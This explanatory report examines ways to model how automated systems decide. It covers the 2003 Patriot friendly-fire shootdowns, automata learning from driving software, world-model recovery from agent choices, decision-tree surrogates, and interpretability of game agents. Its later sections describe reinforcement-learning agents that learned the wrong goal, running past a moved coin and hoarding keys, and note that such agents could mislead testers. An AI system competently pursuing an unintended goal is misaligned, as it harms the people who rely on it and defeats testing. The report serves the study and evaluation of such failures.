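Accounts differ on what the system detected. According to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), US Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile. Hawley says there was no ballistic missile. He attributes the track to electromagnetic interference and says the interceptor's own seeker found the F/A-18 instead. CBS News' *The Patriot Flawed?* cites an Army report of false missile tracks at various Patriot sites, which makes his account plausible.

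If he is right, better criteria for telling aircraft from missiles would not have saved White, because the original track was not an aircraft either. Anyone who looked only at the outcomes would have seen two friendly jets shot down within 11 days and might have searched for a single fault. (The Defense Science Board also describes a third incident, in which a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot took for an enemy one.)

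### Causes outside the software

The RAF board named several contributory factors besides the classification criteria, and a British defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. One factor was poor communications. The battery's own equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. It also suspected that the poor links had made it harder to get the Mode 1 codes.

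The Defense Science Board found a wider version of this problem. Patriot, radar aircraft and warships could not reliably share what they detected or match one another's tracks, so better equipment at one battery would have left much of the problem unsolved.

The crew had completed their training, but it had concentrated on generic threats and covered too little about Iraq's weapons or how to recognise false alarms. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) reports that the Army's own inquiry criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills". The RAF board also judged that the rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing on a misclassified friendly aircraft.

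The Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures for returning to base. If planners had considered the Patriot batteries' positions and likely arcs of fire, they might have routed it differently. Procedures existed for aircraft with failed IFF, but the Tornado's crew could not use them without knowing that their IFF had failed.

US Central Command put more emphasis on the fault in the aircraft. It said that the IFF failure had led Patriot to misidentify the Tornado, and it found no negligence by the battery's crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). This is compatible with the British findings, because the IFF failure explains why Patriot misclassified this particular Tornado, and the broad criteria help to explain why one broken device could put a friendly aircraft in such danger.

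### Would an early evaluation have exposed the fault?

An analyst who had the rule before the war would still have needed to work out which friendly flights met it. That depends on where the batteries are, how aircraft fly home and how often IFF fails, none of which is in the code. Understanding a rule's consequences therefore requires combining it with a description of the traffic. The RAF board found a breakdown in planning and communication between the organisations that would have had to do this.

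The comparison itself need not have been expensive. An analyst could have plotted the approved return routes against the criteria and looked for places where they overlapped near a battery. Even guesses would have been informative. If IFF failed on 1% of flights, and 1% of flights descended past a battery in a way that fitted the criteria, then over 41,000 independent flights:

41,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 4

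These percentages are invented, but a result of that size would have been a good reason to look for another safeguard. Assuming that IFF would fail often was also reasonable. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode 4 performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises.

Testers could have obtained a better estimate by replaying recorded radar tracks of friendly aircraft through the classification software with the IFF replies removed. Recordings would have been good enough because an aircraft does not change course when the software classifies it.

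An early evaluation would probably have shown that Patriot could mistake a returning aircraft for a missile, but it would not have settled how tight the classification criteria should be. Tighter criteria raise the risk of ignoring a real attack, including one by missiles that intelligence officers failed to anticipate. The RAF board thought that the known threat from Iraq justified much tighter criteria, but the right choice might differ in another war.

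The Defense Science Board considered Patriot's automatic operation suited to heavy missile attacks, which did not happen in Iraq. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that Patriot's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of mistakes because the alternative was a nuclear strike. Patriot operated at lower altitudes, in crowded airspace where mistaken identity was much more likely.

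The fault was harder to find in advance than it looks in hindsight. Investigators knew which confusion had occurred, whereas an analyst in 2002 would have had a long list of possible ones. A study of return routes would also have missed the false tracks of 2 April. The Army's inquiry recommended a reprimand for the tactical director on the grounds that he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley accuses the inquiry of hindsight bias for that recommendation.

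Hawley's own claim to foresight also needs some caution. In 1992 he wrote an unpublished paper on the dangers of automation in air defence, and one of the Army's investigators later told him it had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in Iraq. But the paper drew on general research into people and automation, and Hawley says specialists can predict what kinds of errors people will make much better than when or how often.

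Earlier test results are stronger evidence that the Army could have known. According to Hawley, a series of operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem and operators' training did not cover it. The Army assumed that operators would compensate for the errors and never tested whether they could. CBS News reported that the military had confirmed friendly-fire problems in exercises in 1997, 2000 and 2002. In one exercise, a Patriot unit would have shot down four F-16s if its simulated missiles had been real.

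The public accounts do not show that any of these errors involved the criteria for anti-radiation missiles. But the errors were enough to disprove the belief that a crew could trust Patriot's classifications without question. Testers had evidence against the users' decision model before the war, but the users kept relying on the model.

### Changes after 2003

After the F/A-18's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. The units launched no more missiles in the war, and Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force. The head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a control authority after take-off, and that engineers modify the Tornado to warn its crew of every kind of IFF failure.

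The Army added a setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly to an engagement. It also developed new software and tried a coordination centre at battalion level to give decision-makers more complete information. Hawley described friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 as still "all-too-frequent" during the operational test of these changes. Trainees now practise such cases and learn to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar errors still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script.

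The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, reported in 2007 that Patriot worked markedly better with other forces' systems than it had in 2002, but the office was still asking the Army to test Patriot in exercises with many different aircraft types. DOT&E's findings on a later software version are in a classified report from April 2018, according to its annual summary. The Army does not appear to have disclosed whether it narrowed the criteria for anti-radiation missiles, so outsiders cannot tell whether a descending aircraft with a broken IFF system would still meet them.

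## Learning a state-machine model from driving software

The Patriot launch of 2 April 2003 depended on how two of the system's settings interacted. Engineers can describe such behaviour as a state machine, a list of the conditions a system can be in and the inputs that move it between them. A program called a model checker can then search the state machine for any route to a forbidden state, such as a launch that nobody approved.

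Working out software's state machine by hand is slow, and the result goes out of date whenever a programmer changes the code. In *Automatically Learning Formal Models from Autonomous Driving Software*, Selvaraj, Farooqui and colleagues (2022) tried to automate the job. The team, from Chalmers University of Technology and the Swedish self-driving software company Zenseact, studied code that Zenseact was writing to manage lane changes. They built their model by running the code and recording what it did, whereas the IDA proposal has testers read the model from the design when they have a readable one. The study is four years old and concerns a civilian car, but it covers real driving software and reports its failures in detail.

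### How a program learns a state machine

The technique is called active automata learning, and its best-known algorithm is L*, which Dana Angluin published in 1987. Suppose a controller receives one reading at a time, showing whether the next lane is clear or blocked, and permits a lane change only after two clear readings in a row. The learning program has no access to this rule. It can only reset the controller, feed it a sequence of readings and record whether the controller permits a lane change at the end. Each trial is called a membership query.

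The program first tests the controller with no readings, then with one blocked reading, then with one clear reading. The controller does not permit a change in any of these tests, so the simplest hypothesis is a machine with a single state that never permits one.

Next comes an equivalence query, which is a search for any sequence on which the hypothesis and the controller disagree. Two clear readings are such a counterexample, because the controller permits a change and the hypothesis does not. The program adds this sequence to its table and finds a conflict. It had treated "no readings" and "one clear reading" as the same state, since the controller refuses a change after either. But one more clear reading leads to a refusal in the first case and to permission in the second, so they must be different states. The program adds a column for what happens after one further clear reading and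 fills it in with more queries:

| Readings so far | Change permitted? | Permitted after one more clear reading? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Clear | No | Yes |
| Clear, clear | Yes | Yes |
| Blocked | No | No |
| Clear, blocked | No | No |
| Clear, clear, blocked | No | No |
| Clear, clear, clear | Yes | Yes |

The rows contain three patterns, so the new hypothesis has three states. The last four rows give the remaining transitions: a blocked reading always leads back to the starting state, and a third clear reading does not change the state. A second search finds no counterexample, so the program stops after using the results of 11 different sequences.

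L* always ends with the smallest correct machine if something answers every equivalence query correctly. In theory, an all-knowing oracle answers these queries, but testers of real code do not have one.

### The lane-change module

Zenseact's module, the Lateral State Manager, sits between a planner that chooses a lane and a path planner that works out how to get there. In each update cycle, it receives a request (left, right or none), decides whether the lane change should move to its next stage, and sends commands to the path planner. Its designers wrote it in MATLAB, a programming language common in the car industry, as a state machine with seven states.

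This made it a favourable case, because the researchers knew that the code contained a small state machine. They acknowledge that they chose code they were familiar with and might have accidentally picked a piece that suited the method.

The module's decisions depend on ten calls to functions elsewhere in the car's software. The researchers replaced each call with a yes-or-no input that the learning program could set freely. With three possible requests, this gives 3 × 2¹⁰, or 3,072, possible combinations of inputs on each cycle. Half of these could not have an effect in any state, which left 1,536.

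L* could not cope with that many. After 13 hours and about 500,000 membership queries, the longest run had reached a hypothesis with 8 states and 231 transitions, and the algorithm never finished before the computer ran out of memory. The researchers then tried LearnLib, a well-regarded open-source version, which also ran out of memory, so a badly written program was probably not to blame. In the worst case, the number of membership queries grows with the number of inputs times the cube of the number of states. For a machine with six states, that comes to

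1,536 × 6³ = 331,776

and the equivalence queries come on top.

A different algorithm, the Modular Plant Learner, finished in 68 seconds. It reads the code's internal variables, so it does not have to infer the code's state from a long series of outputs. Starting from the initial state, it tries every input, adds each new state to a queue, and continues until the queue is empty. It found 37 states and 687 transitions. Many of those states had the same future behaviour, and merging them left 6 states and 114 transitions. The designers' version had seven states, but two of them also had the same future behaviour and were merged.

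The researchers went back to L* and used their knowledge of the module to shrink its set of inputs. They combined the yes-or-no inputs that affected only one state, which reduced the number of inputs from ten to six. They then found that the decision logic used only four combinations of those six.

| Inputs available on each step | L* | Modular Plant Learner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,536 | Ran out of memory | Finished in 68 seconds |
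| 192 (six yes-or-no inputs) | Ran out of memory | Not reported |
| 12 (four combinations) | Finished | Not reported |
| 23 (setting one value at a time) | Failed | Failed |

The last row shows why having fewer inputs is not enough. If each step sets only one value, the model needs separate states to keep track of the others, so the number of states grows sharply.

The unfinished run had already reached eight states, but the minimised model has six. This is puzzling because an L* hypothesis should never have more states than the smallest correct machine. Selvaraj and colleagues do not explain the difference. The two runs may have been set up differently, for example in which states counted as the end of a lane change, or one of the models may be wrong.

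The researchers compared the learned model with one that somebody had built by hand from the same code, and stepped through simulations of the model and the code side by side. They found no discrepancy, though they call this validation "rather superficial". A bug they already knew about also appeared in the learned model when they entered the inputs that trigger it. This is encouraging, because a model that left out the code's faults would be useless for finding them. But they report no new bugs, and they did not run a model checker, because the module's requirements existed only as informal text. The study shows that a program can learn a model of this kind, but not how much the model would help someone looking for unknown faults.

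### What the abstraction leaves out

The learned model can describe exactly how the module moves between states for given answers to its ten questions, but it doesn't predict when those answers will occur. Zenseact kept the details confidential, but one question might be whether the gap in the next lane is long enough. The model may correctly predict that the car starts to change lanes when the answer is yes. If the function that measures the gap overlooks a motorcycle, the car could hit it even though the model describes the module accurately.

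In IDA's terms, the model covers part of how the car chooses its next action. It excludes the planner's choice of lane and the car's perception of the traffic. Each update cycle is one step in the model, whatever the car's speed.

Because the learning program sets each answer freely, it will try inputs on which two functions disagree even if they always agree on the real car. The model will then include behaviour that never happens on the road. This may produce false alarms, but it doesn't hide any of the module's behaviour.

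Combining inputs can hide faults. Suppose the small controller had separate radar and camera readings, and an engineer who believed they always agreed replaced them with a single input, "both clear" or "both blocked". If the code wrongly permitted a lane change when only the radar read clear, the learning program would never send the input that exposes the mistake. The 12-input model carries this kind of risk. Selvaraj and colleagues say they reduced the inputs by hand to explore the limits of L*, and that these reductions are prone to error and leave some inputs untried.

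It is common to verify a model in place of a complicated system, according to *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Leahy, Asgari and colleagues, 2024), a paper written for an IEEE working group. The model has to preserve whatever the requirement depends on. A rule that the car must never skip a stage of a lane change depends only on the states, so the Zenseact model could be used to check it. A rule against cutting in front of faster traffic depends on speeds, which the model does not contain.

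### Why tests cannot prove the model equal to the code

In practice, a finite set of tests replaces the oracle. If the tests find no counterexample, the learning program treats the model as equivalent to the system, as *Automata Learning* (2025) explains.

The Zenseact study generated its tests with the W-method, which is guaranteed to reveal any difference between the hypothesis and the code as long as the code has no more states than the testers allow for. The number of tests grows quickly with each extra state allowed. To cover one state beyond those in the hypothesis, the tests must include every sequence of two inputs from each known state. There are 144 such sequences with 12 inputs and 2,359,296 with 1,536 inputs. Covering two extra states requires every sequence of three inputs, and with 1,536 inputs there are about 3.6 billion of those.

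The guarantee also depends on how many states the real machine has, which testers of a black box do not know. Suppose the small controller stores its count of clear readings in a single byte, which holds values only up to 255. The 256th clear reading in a row resets the count to zero, and the controller wrongly refuses a lane change. The real machine then has 256 states, but the three-state model is correct for every sequence with fewer than 256 clear readings in a row. If a tester picks readings at random, half of them clear, the chance that any given stretch of 256 is all clear is 1 in 2²⁵⁶. But on the road, a car that takes ten readings a second would reach the fault after about 26 seconds beside an empty lane.

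Longer tests would catch this fault, but however many tests a team runs, the software could match the model on all of them and still differ one reading after the longest test ends.

Learning works better if testers can read the code's variables. A program that could read the count would step through all 256 values almost immediately and find the fault. But it needs access to every variable that matters. If it could read only whether the controller currently permits a change, one clear reading would appear to lead back to the starting state. The program would stop there, with a model in which the controller never permits a lane change. The Modular Plant Learner's 68-second result similarly depends on the researchers having given it the right variables. Defence testers may not get access to any variables, since the programmes IDA had encountered refused them this kind of access.

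A correct model can also become wrong when the software changes. Leahy and colleagues call for methods to detect when a model no longer matches what it represents. For a module as small as Zenseact's, developers could learn a new model after every change and compare it with the old one. Selvaraj and colleagues suggest using such comparisons to find unintended differences between versions, which may be more realistic than using learned models to prove the software correct. Someone would still have to check that the ten yes-or-no inputs were a fair replacement for the new version's function calls.

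### Work in 2025 and 2026

Large sets of inputs were the main obstacle at Zenseact, and researchers have since worked on having the learning program group inputs automatically. *Active Learning of Symbolic Mealy Automata* (2025) presents an algorithm for learning Mealy automata, which are state machines that give an output with each transition, when there are infinitely many possible inputs. The algorithm works with a limited set of concrete inputs and adds to it when an equivalence query shows that the set is too coarse. This could replace some of the grouping that the Zenseact researchers did by hand, and the algorithm would separate two inputs on the basis of a test. It still depends on the search for counterexamples, so it will miss any difference between inputs that the tests don't reveal.

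The closest later application to driving is in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS* (human-cyber-physical systems, 2025), which describes using L* to learn a state machine from a simulated human driver. The simulated driver was built in ACT-R, a software architecture for imitating human thinking. The researchers wanted a compact account of how a driver might respond, for use by the car's automation. They replaced the equivalence query with random input sequences, which would be very unlikely to find a fault like the one at the 256th clear reading.

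Querying is also impractical for some newer systems. *Learning Correct Behavior from Examples* (2026) points out that an AI agent operating a live computer interface cannot repeat its work thousands of times for a learning program. It proposes a method that uses 2 to 10 recorded runs to identify the steps every successful run must pass through. Testers can use those steps to check whether a later run went normally, but they would learn much less about what the agent will do in situations unlike those recorded.

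A large neural network lacks a small set of readable states that automata learning could find, so researchers often settle for approximate surrogate models. However, a theorem establishes what testers can recover, exactly or nearly so, from the choices of any sufficiently capable agent, whatever its internal structure.

### Recovering an agent's predictions from its choices

An agent's policy is the rule that determines its next action from its goal and everything that has happened so far. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that if an agent is good enough at achieving the goals it is given, its policy contains an approximate world model, meaning the probability that each action in each state will lead to each possible next state. Testers can extract these probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching what it does,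 without access to its internals.

The method makes the car choose between two bets. Suppose a car signals to join a line of traffic, and other drivers make room 70% of the time. A tester who doesn't know this figure gives the car a goal it can meet in either of two ways over ten attempts: drivers make room at most r times, or more than r times. The car must commit to one with its first action, for example by flashing its left or right indicator.

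If r is 6, the chance of more than six successes is 65%, so a perfect agent bets on "more". If r is 7, the chance of more than seven is 38%, so it bets on "at most". The tester sees the car's bet change between r = 6 and r = 7 and can infer that drivers make room between about 65% and 74% of the time. A longer series of attempts would narrow the range. The tester needs only the car's first action each time, so the ten attempts don't have to take place.

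An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late when the two bets are nearly equal. The theorem limits the resulting error under these assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change.
- The agent observes the state completely, has at least two actions to choose from, and always acts the same way given the same history and goal.
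- For every goal with up to n steps, including choices between several sequences of steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have.

If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the tester's estimate, then for n greater than 1

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If an agent's chance of success is always at least 90% of the best possible (δ = 0.1) and it can handle goals of 100 steps, the estimate of a 70% probability will be off by at most 7 percentage points. If it can handle only ten steps, the error could be as large as 23 points. Agents that pursue longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about their surroundings. Richens and colleagues also prove that nothing can be recovered from an agent that is competent only at goals for the next step.

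The bound is weak for rare events. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, the error for the same 100-step agent could be nearly 0.5 percentage points, almost five times the probability. Such an agent could meet every assumption without having learned that the event is possible. This is a serious limit for weapons testing, where the acceptable chance of a catastrophic failure may be one in a million.

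The researchers tried a simplified version of their method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's third assumption. The average error in the recovered probabilities still shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The assumption may therefore be stricter than necessary, although results from such a small environment are weak evidence of how the method would work on a road or a battlefield.

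In *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) has since relaxed some of the other assumptions. The paper extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided δ is below one half, and shows that competence at a smaller set of goals is enough. Cifuentes also claims an extension to environments that the agent can only partly observe.

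### Why predictions are only part of a decision model

To predict whether an autonomous car will pull out, a tester needs to know the car's goals and how it weighs a delay against a collision, as well as its estimate of how likely other drivers are to make room. Two cars might both estimate a 70% chance that drivers will make room, but one might pull out while the other waits until the chance is 95%.

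The original theorem also leaves out perception, because it assumes the agent always observes the true state. IDA's hypothetical car would misread the edge of a cliff road even if it predicted the effects of steering correctly.

The theorem concerns how the environment really works, and Richens and colleagues say that it does not show whether the agent uses this information to plan. They offer a variant that assumes the agent acts almost optimally according to its own predictions, whether or not they are right. The same procedure then recovers those predictions. This would be more useful to testers, who could discover, for example, that a car expects drivers to make room 90% of the time when they do so only 70% of the time. But testers would have to justify assuming that the car acts consistently on its predictions.

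The original assumption is no easier to check. To show that an agent achieves 90% of the best possible success rate, testers need to know the best possible rate, which depends on the probabilities they are trying to recover. They can calculate that rate in a simulation they built themselves, but there they already know the probabilities. In the field, they would have to argue from the agent's record that it meets the 90% threshold, which again raises the problem of generalising from tested situations to untested ones.

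Both versions also require an agent that accepts and pursues any goal the tester sets. Many autonomous systems cannot be given a goal such as "at most six successes in ten attempts". A trained agent may also have learned to pursue a different goal from the one its designers intended, in which case its choices between the two bets could be misleading.

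## Game-playing agents whose apparent goals were tested

Simple video games are the easiest place to detect that an agent has learned the wrong goal, because researchers control everything on the screen and can replay a scene repeatedly. The agents are neural networks that learned to play by reinforcement learning. To model how such an agent decides, researchers can either fit a human-readable model to its behaviour or examine the network's activations.

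### Copying a network into a decision tree

A surrogate is a simple model that somebody trains to copy a complicated one. Decision trees are a common choice because people can follow them. A tree asks a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is above the paddle, and the answers lead to an action. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, a method for fitting such a tree to a game-playing network. For the bat-and-ball game Pong, it works like this:

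1. The network plays some games, and VIPER records each state of the game with the action the network chose.
2. VIPER weights each state by how much the worst available action would cost there.
3. It draws a training set in which costly states appear more often, and fits a tree to that set.
4. The tree plays some games, and VIPER records what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches.
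5. VIPER adds these states to its collection and returns to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, it keeps the tree that does best in a final comparison.

The fourth step is needed because the tree makes mistakes. If it lets the ball get too far away, it will reach states that never come up when the network plays, and it could not learn to recover from them without examples.

The weights come from the network's own estimates of future reward. If V(s) is the estimate for state s when the network picks its usual action, and Q(s, a) is the estimate after action a, then the weight is

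w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all the available actions. While the ball is travelling away from the paddle, no single move makes much difference and the weight is close to zero. Just before the ball arrives, a wrong move loses the point, so the training set will contain many copies of that state.

In the 2018 experiments, the Pong network scored the maximum of 21 points in each of 50 games. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of ten games each and produced a tree with 769 nodes (questions and final actions) that also scored 21. An older method without the weights needed 7,967 nodes for the same score. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart. Controlling a simulated running robot took 9,757 nodes, and that tree scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are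 larger than they need to be for their performance.

Few people could read the tree's 769 nodes and understand clearly how the network plays, but software can search them very quickly. Bastani and colleagues' program took under three seconds to calculate how far the readings at a given moment in Pong could change before the tree chose a different action. A leading tool for verifying neural networks took between 12 and 649 seconds to do the same for a network at four such moments, and it had not finished the fifth after an hour.

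The Pong tree also leaves out perception. The network played from images of the screen, whereas the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle as numbers that the researchers had extracted. If the network failed to detect the ball against a bright background, the tree could not predict the resulting miss.

### What fidelity measures

A surrogate's fidelity is the share of a stated set of n states in which it picks the same action as the network:

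F = (number of states where m(s) = π(s)) ÷ n

Here m is the surrogate and π is the network's policy. *MoËT* (2019), which describes how to combine several small trees, reports fidelity separately from reward, because a copy can play well while making different moves from the original. Bastani and colleagues report rewards and tree sizes but not fidelity, which suits their purpose because they intended the tree to replace the network. A tester whose armed force will field the network needs to know how often the tree and the network choose different moves.

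VIPER produced a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong with a wall in place of the opponent, and the tree played perfectly in trials. A program that checks logical formulas then found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can swing back and forth and miss it. The original network did not have this fault, so a tester using the tree as a model of it would have predicted a failure that doesn't happen. The researchers repaired the tree by adding one node and proved that the new version never loses, but the proof doesn't apply to the network. They acknowledge that they could not tell whether the network had other faults.

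A copy with very high fidelity can still perform terribly. Bastani and colleagues analyse an example in which an agent moves along a corridor for, say, 300 time steps. The best policy walks left until it reaches a side exit worth 300 points, then leaves through it. A copy that always walks left differs only at the exit, so its fidelity is 99.7%, but it walks past the exit and scores nothing. A copy that always walks right has a fidelity of 0.3% but reaches another prize worth more than 299 points.

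A tester can correct for this by weighting fidelity too. Suppose a car meets 1,000 situations, of which 990 have a weight of 1 and ten have a weight of 100. A surrogate that is wrong in five of the ten serious situations and right everywhere else has a plain fidelity of 99.5%. Its weighted fidelity is

(990 × 1 + 5 × 100) ÷ (990 × 1 + 10 × 100) ≈ 75%

VIPER's weights might not be suitable, because they come from the reward the network learned to collect. If the developers left pedestrians out of that reward, the weights would not account for them either. Testers would have to set their own weights, based on the harm a wrong prediction could cause.

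### DARPA's programme and explanations after the fact

Surrogate fitting is a form of model induction, an approach the IDA researchers took from DARPA's Explainable AI programme. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and funded four years of research from 2017, according to a retrospective by Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021). Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that the aim was to create AI systems that end users could understand and appropriately trust. The programme's researchers therefore studied explanation interfaces and the psychology of explanation as well as the underlying models.

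DARPA's briefing slides, which the National Academies published, define model induction as experimenting with a machine-learning model "to infer an approximate explainable model". David Gunning, who managed the programme, told AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, that some military users need to know exactly how an AI system approached a decision. An approximate model may not meet that need.

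Critics of after-the-fact explanations argue that an explanation built from a finished system's behaviour may be plausible but wrong about the cause. It may even increase users' trust, since people tend to find clear explanations reassuring whether or not they are correct.

A surrogate tree that gets the cause of the network's behaviour wrong may be accurate elsewhere but fail in the cases where testers need its predictions. Whether the tree works the way the network does can therefore matter even to testers who only need predictions.

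### Moving the coin

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle unfamiliar levels. A character starts at the far left of each level and has to get past obstacles to a coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the character collects the coin or hits an obstacle, or after 1,000 time steps.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated game levels. The levels varied a great deal, but each had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agents learned to reach the coin reliably, and anyone watching would have concluded that it was their goal. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as competently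 as before.

A success rate alone would have made this hard to see. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment and found that its agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only 3.63 points more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. A character running to the right will often hit the coin by accident, so without the baseline, the trained agent might have seemed to be seeking coins but doing it badly. The paper attributes the difference to the trained agent being better at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison by working out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. Their agents missed the visible coin less often than that, so it may have influenced them slightly.

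This differs from an ordinary failure because the agents remain competent. To make the distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compare whether an agent's path is better explained by a goal or by a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. They calculated the probability that a path was goal-directed for scripted paths in a 20-by-20 grid. It was 0.9999 when the path led efficiently to where the goal used to be, and 0.07 when the path wandered at random from an unfamiliar starting point. Both kinds of path miss the goal, but an agent that moves capably towards the wrong place can do much more damage. The researchers acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

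Moving the coin ruled out one decision model but did not establish another, because the agents might have been heading either right or for the wall at the end. The researchers tested this by making the wall permeable, a good example of a test point where rival models predict different behaviour. In all 114 runs that reached the wall, the agent went through it and kept going right.

During training, a second part of the network, called the critic, estimates how much reward will follow from each state. The critic gave its highest values to states where the character was touching the wall, and its estimates did not discernibly change when a coin was present. Maps of the pixels that influenced the critic also highlighted the wall. A tester who used the critic to infer the agent's goal would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

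### Why high fidelity did not identify the cause

In the training levels, "the agent runs to the coin" and "the agent runs to the right" predict almost the same moves, so either rule would have had nearly perfect fidelity no matter how many runs anyone collected from those levels. The same problem would have affected VIPER, because although it gathers states that the network would not reach by itself, all of them would come from levels with the coin at the end.

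A few unusual cases in the test set would not necessarily lower the figure much. If the coin is out of place in 20 of 1,000 levels, the coin rule is wrong in at most those 20, so it predicts the agent's route correctly in at least 98% of levels. Scoring move by move raises the figure further, because the two rules agree until the agent passes the coin.

The choice of inputs can also determine the result in advance. If an analyst gives the decision tree the coin's position but not the distance to the end of the level, the tree can only describe the agent as following the coin, and that description would closely match the agent's behaviour on the training levels.

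*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formal version of this limit. When an agent can observe only part of its environment, recordings of other agents acting freely do not in general determine what would happen if somebody intervened. The result concerns learning to act by watching others, but a tester who has only recordings of normal play faces much the same problem. The paper also shows that experiments do not in general reveal how a system behaves when left alone, which is a reason to also keep records of ordinary runs.

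Developers can prevent some of these failures during training. Langosco and colleagues found that agents became much better at pursuing the coin when its position was random in just 2% of training levels, and that more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which spreading the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level was enough to train agents that could find coins anywhere.

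These figures would be unsafe as general rules. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, agents learned to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner, the agents kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Testers could still ask developers which features always occurred together in the training data, and use each pair to design a test.

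Two further experiments show how hard it can be to guess what goal an agent has learned. In one, agents learned to go to a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In the other, agents were rewarded for opening chests, which required keys. Keys were scarce in training, and when the researchers made them plentiful, the agents went out of their way to collect them all before opening the last chests. In IDA's terms, this was a fault in goal-setting, because the agents prioritised a sub-goal that had been useful in training after it was no longer needed.

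### Finding plans inside a Sokoban agent

Moving the coin tests a decision model from outside. Researchers with access to a network's activations can also look for the information that drives its choices and try changing it. The most thorough work of this kind on a game agent concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a walled grid. The player cannot pull a box, so one careless push can make a level impossible to solve.

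In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that played on an 8-by-8 grid with four boxes. The network had no built-in planner. It had three layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square, and ran three rounds of computation before each move.

The researchers guessed that a planning agent would keep track of two things for each square: the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either answer can also be "never". They looked for this information with linear probes, which are very simple classifiers. For each of the five possible answers, a probe multiplies a square's 32 activations by 32 learned weights and adds up the results, then predicts the answer with the highest total. A probe has only 160 weights, so it can't do much reasoning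 of its own. As a check, the researchers trained other probes on the picture of the board instead of the activations, and these did far worse.

When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when the first choice was blocked. The predictions became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, as expected if the network was using the time to improve a plan.

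All this could still have been a by-product of whatever really chose the moves. Bush and colleagues therefore altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent would normally take the short one. Then they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route:

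new activations = old activations + probe weights for the chosen answer

An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the researchers also added random weights of a similar size.

| Layer altered | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
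| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is much better evidence of a cause than accurate prediction alone. But the random weights succeeded surprisingly often, and their results varied widely from set to set, so some of the effect in the first two layers may have come from disturbing the network in any way. The 200 levels of each type were also reflected and rotated versions of only 25 designs, so they are less independent than 200 separate designs would be.

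Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a similar network that played from images and found that its plans predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. A tester might have recorded this as a fault, but the researchers found that the extra steps gave the network more time to compute.

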